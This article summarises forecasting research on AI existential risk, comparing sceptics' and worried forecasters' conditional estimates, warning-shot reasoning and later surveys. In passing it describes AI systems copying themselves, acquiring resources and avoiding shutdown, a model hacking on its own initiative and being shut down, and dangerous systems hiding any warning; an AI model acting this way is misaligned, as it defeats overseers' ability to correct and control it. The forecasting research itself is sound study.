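The table shows some of the events the participants considered, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each event, it gives each group's estimate of the event's probability, then the group's forecasts of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. The figures are medians, and not everyone answered every question, so they aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

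| Event | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: forecast if yes / if no | Worried group: chance of event | Worried group: forecast if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
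| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| AI is behind at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks, and a security breach kills or injures 100 people | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% | 21% / 21% |

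Both the sceptics and the worried group would learn most from a change of mind among people they already trusted. That is sensible, because those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but it doesn't identify what to look for. Apart from this, the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems that actually sought power, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment and about war. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggests that the worried group expected a war to set off a rush, like the Manhattan Project, to build more powerful AI.

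The cyberattack question is the closest of these to the recorded misuse of AI, and knowing its answer would have had practically no value for either group. Most participants would have kept the same forecast even if AI-assisted attacks had hurt people and been among the most expensive in the world. They spent only about ten minutes on the question, so they didn't consider it carefully, but the answers fit the view that ordinary misuse is weak evidence about extinction risk.

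A separate survey in the same study suggests one reason. The worried group's median forecasts of extinction by 2100 were 12% for an AI system killing everyone deliberately, 3% for one doing so by accident, and 0.5% for people using AI to do it. The sceptics' forecasts were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Adding medians is only a rough guide, but it puts misuse at about 3% of the worried group's total and about half of the sceptics'. The worried group therefore had less reason than the sceptics to treat crime reports as evidence about extinction risk.

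Sceptics took misuse more seriously when the outcome was less final than extinction. They put the chance that it would cause a large fall in human wellbeing by 2100 at 4%, compared with the worried group's 2%. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life much worse (30% for sceptics and 40% for the worried group). Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450, so events before 2030 can't do much to settle the disagreement.

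### Two effects of a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. It gives people a reason to think AI is more dangerous than they had believed. It may also frighten governments and companies into taking precautions, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. When forecasters say how a warning shot would change their estimates, they are combining these two effects.

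Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if it is and zero otherwise. The overall risk is then 10%. Suppose also that a warning shot has a 50% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 5% chance if it isn't, because accidents happen with safe technologies too. A warning shot would then raise the chance that AI is dangerous to about 77%.

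| Effect of the response on the danger | Overall forecast beforehand | Forecast after a warning shot | Forecast if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 31% | 6% |
| Cuts it by half | 7.5% | 15% | 6% |
| Cuts it by nine-tenths | 5.5% | 3% | 6% |

In the middle row, the forecast doubles after the warning shot, even though a warning shot lowers the risk in a dangerous world from 40% to 20%. The forecast rises only because people have learned that they are probably in a dangerous world.

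The same confusion affects forecasts about policy. Strict AI laws may reduce the risk, but a government may have passed them because something alarming happened. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their forecast "conditional on" each event, and think most considered both the event's effects and what it would signal about the world. They therefore can't say whether participants thought the event itself would help or harm.

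Some of the worried participants said they would become more worried if METR found dangerous abilities in AI, because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Others said they would become less worried, because somebody would have caught the problem in time. One participant saw both effects and did not know what the net effect would be.

Participants' answers could change direction when they thought for longer. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and the second, within three years, at least ten times as bad. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting point. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The extra time may have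 let them think more about how governments would respond, but the forecasts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

In the conditional trees study, by contrast, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, questioned this because he found it far from obvious that the evidence of danger would outweigh the benefit of a stronger response. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at not giving any warning.

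The top-scoring question in that study avoids some of the ambiguity because it combines large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response. Anyone who learns that both have happened can't hope that the deaths will lead to better precautions. Future studies could go further by asking forecasters for two estimates, one assuming that a disaster leads to strong safeguards and one assuming that it leads to none. The difference would show how much forecasters expect the safeguards to reduce the risk.

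### What has happened since

Most of the questions in both studies don't resolve until 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues proposed waiting until then to check whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative questions to the public, so that anyone can compare public forecasts with the original ones.

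One event from the adversarial collaboration may already have happened. In it, a developer tries to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after the system hacked something on its own initiative or sought power in some other way. OpenAI shut down the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which would count if the model cost enough. In 2023, the median sceptic said that such an event would put their forecast at 0.2%, and the median worried participant said 30%. The sceptic's estimate would have doubled, but the two would be further apart in percentage points than at the end of the study.

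Forecasters don't always react to events as they expect to. The worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of those six gave the growing political response to AI as the reason. Participants' statements that they would change their minds in 2030 therefore deserve some caution.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from an earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side much there either. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International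 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

These misses give reason to doubt the sceptics' slow timelines, but they don't show that the worried group is right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because experts were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about green technology. People who made better short-term predictions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others.

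Newer surveys can better show whether people change their minds, because they question a panel of experts and superforecasters repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, repeated for the first time a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The next round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, smaller AI disasters, and losses from cybercrime. If the panel answers these questions again after a year of unusually high cybercrime losses, researchers can see whether its estimates of catastrophe also change.

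In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of ability. The experts also underestimated what existing models could do. An expert who learns that a model has already reached one of those levels should, by their own reasoning, raise their estimate even if no attack has occurred.
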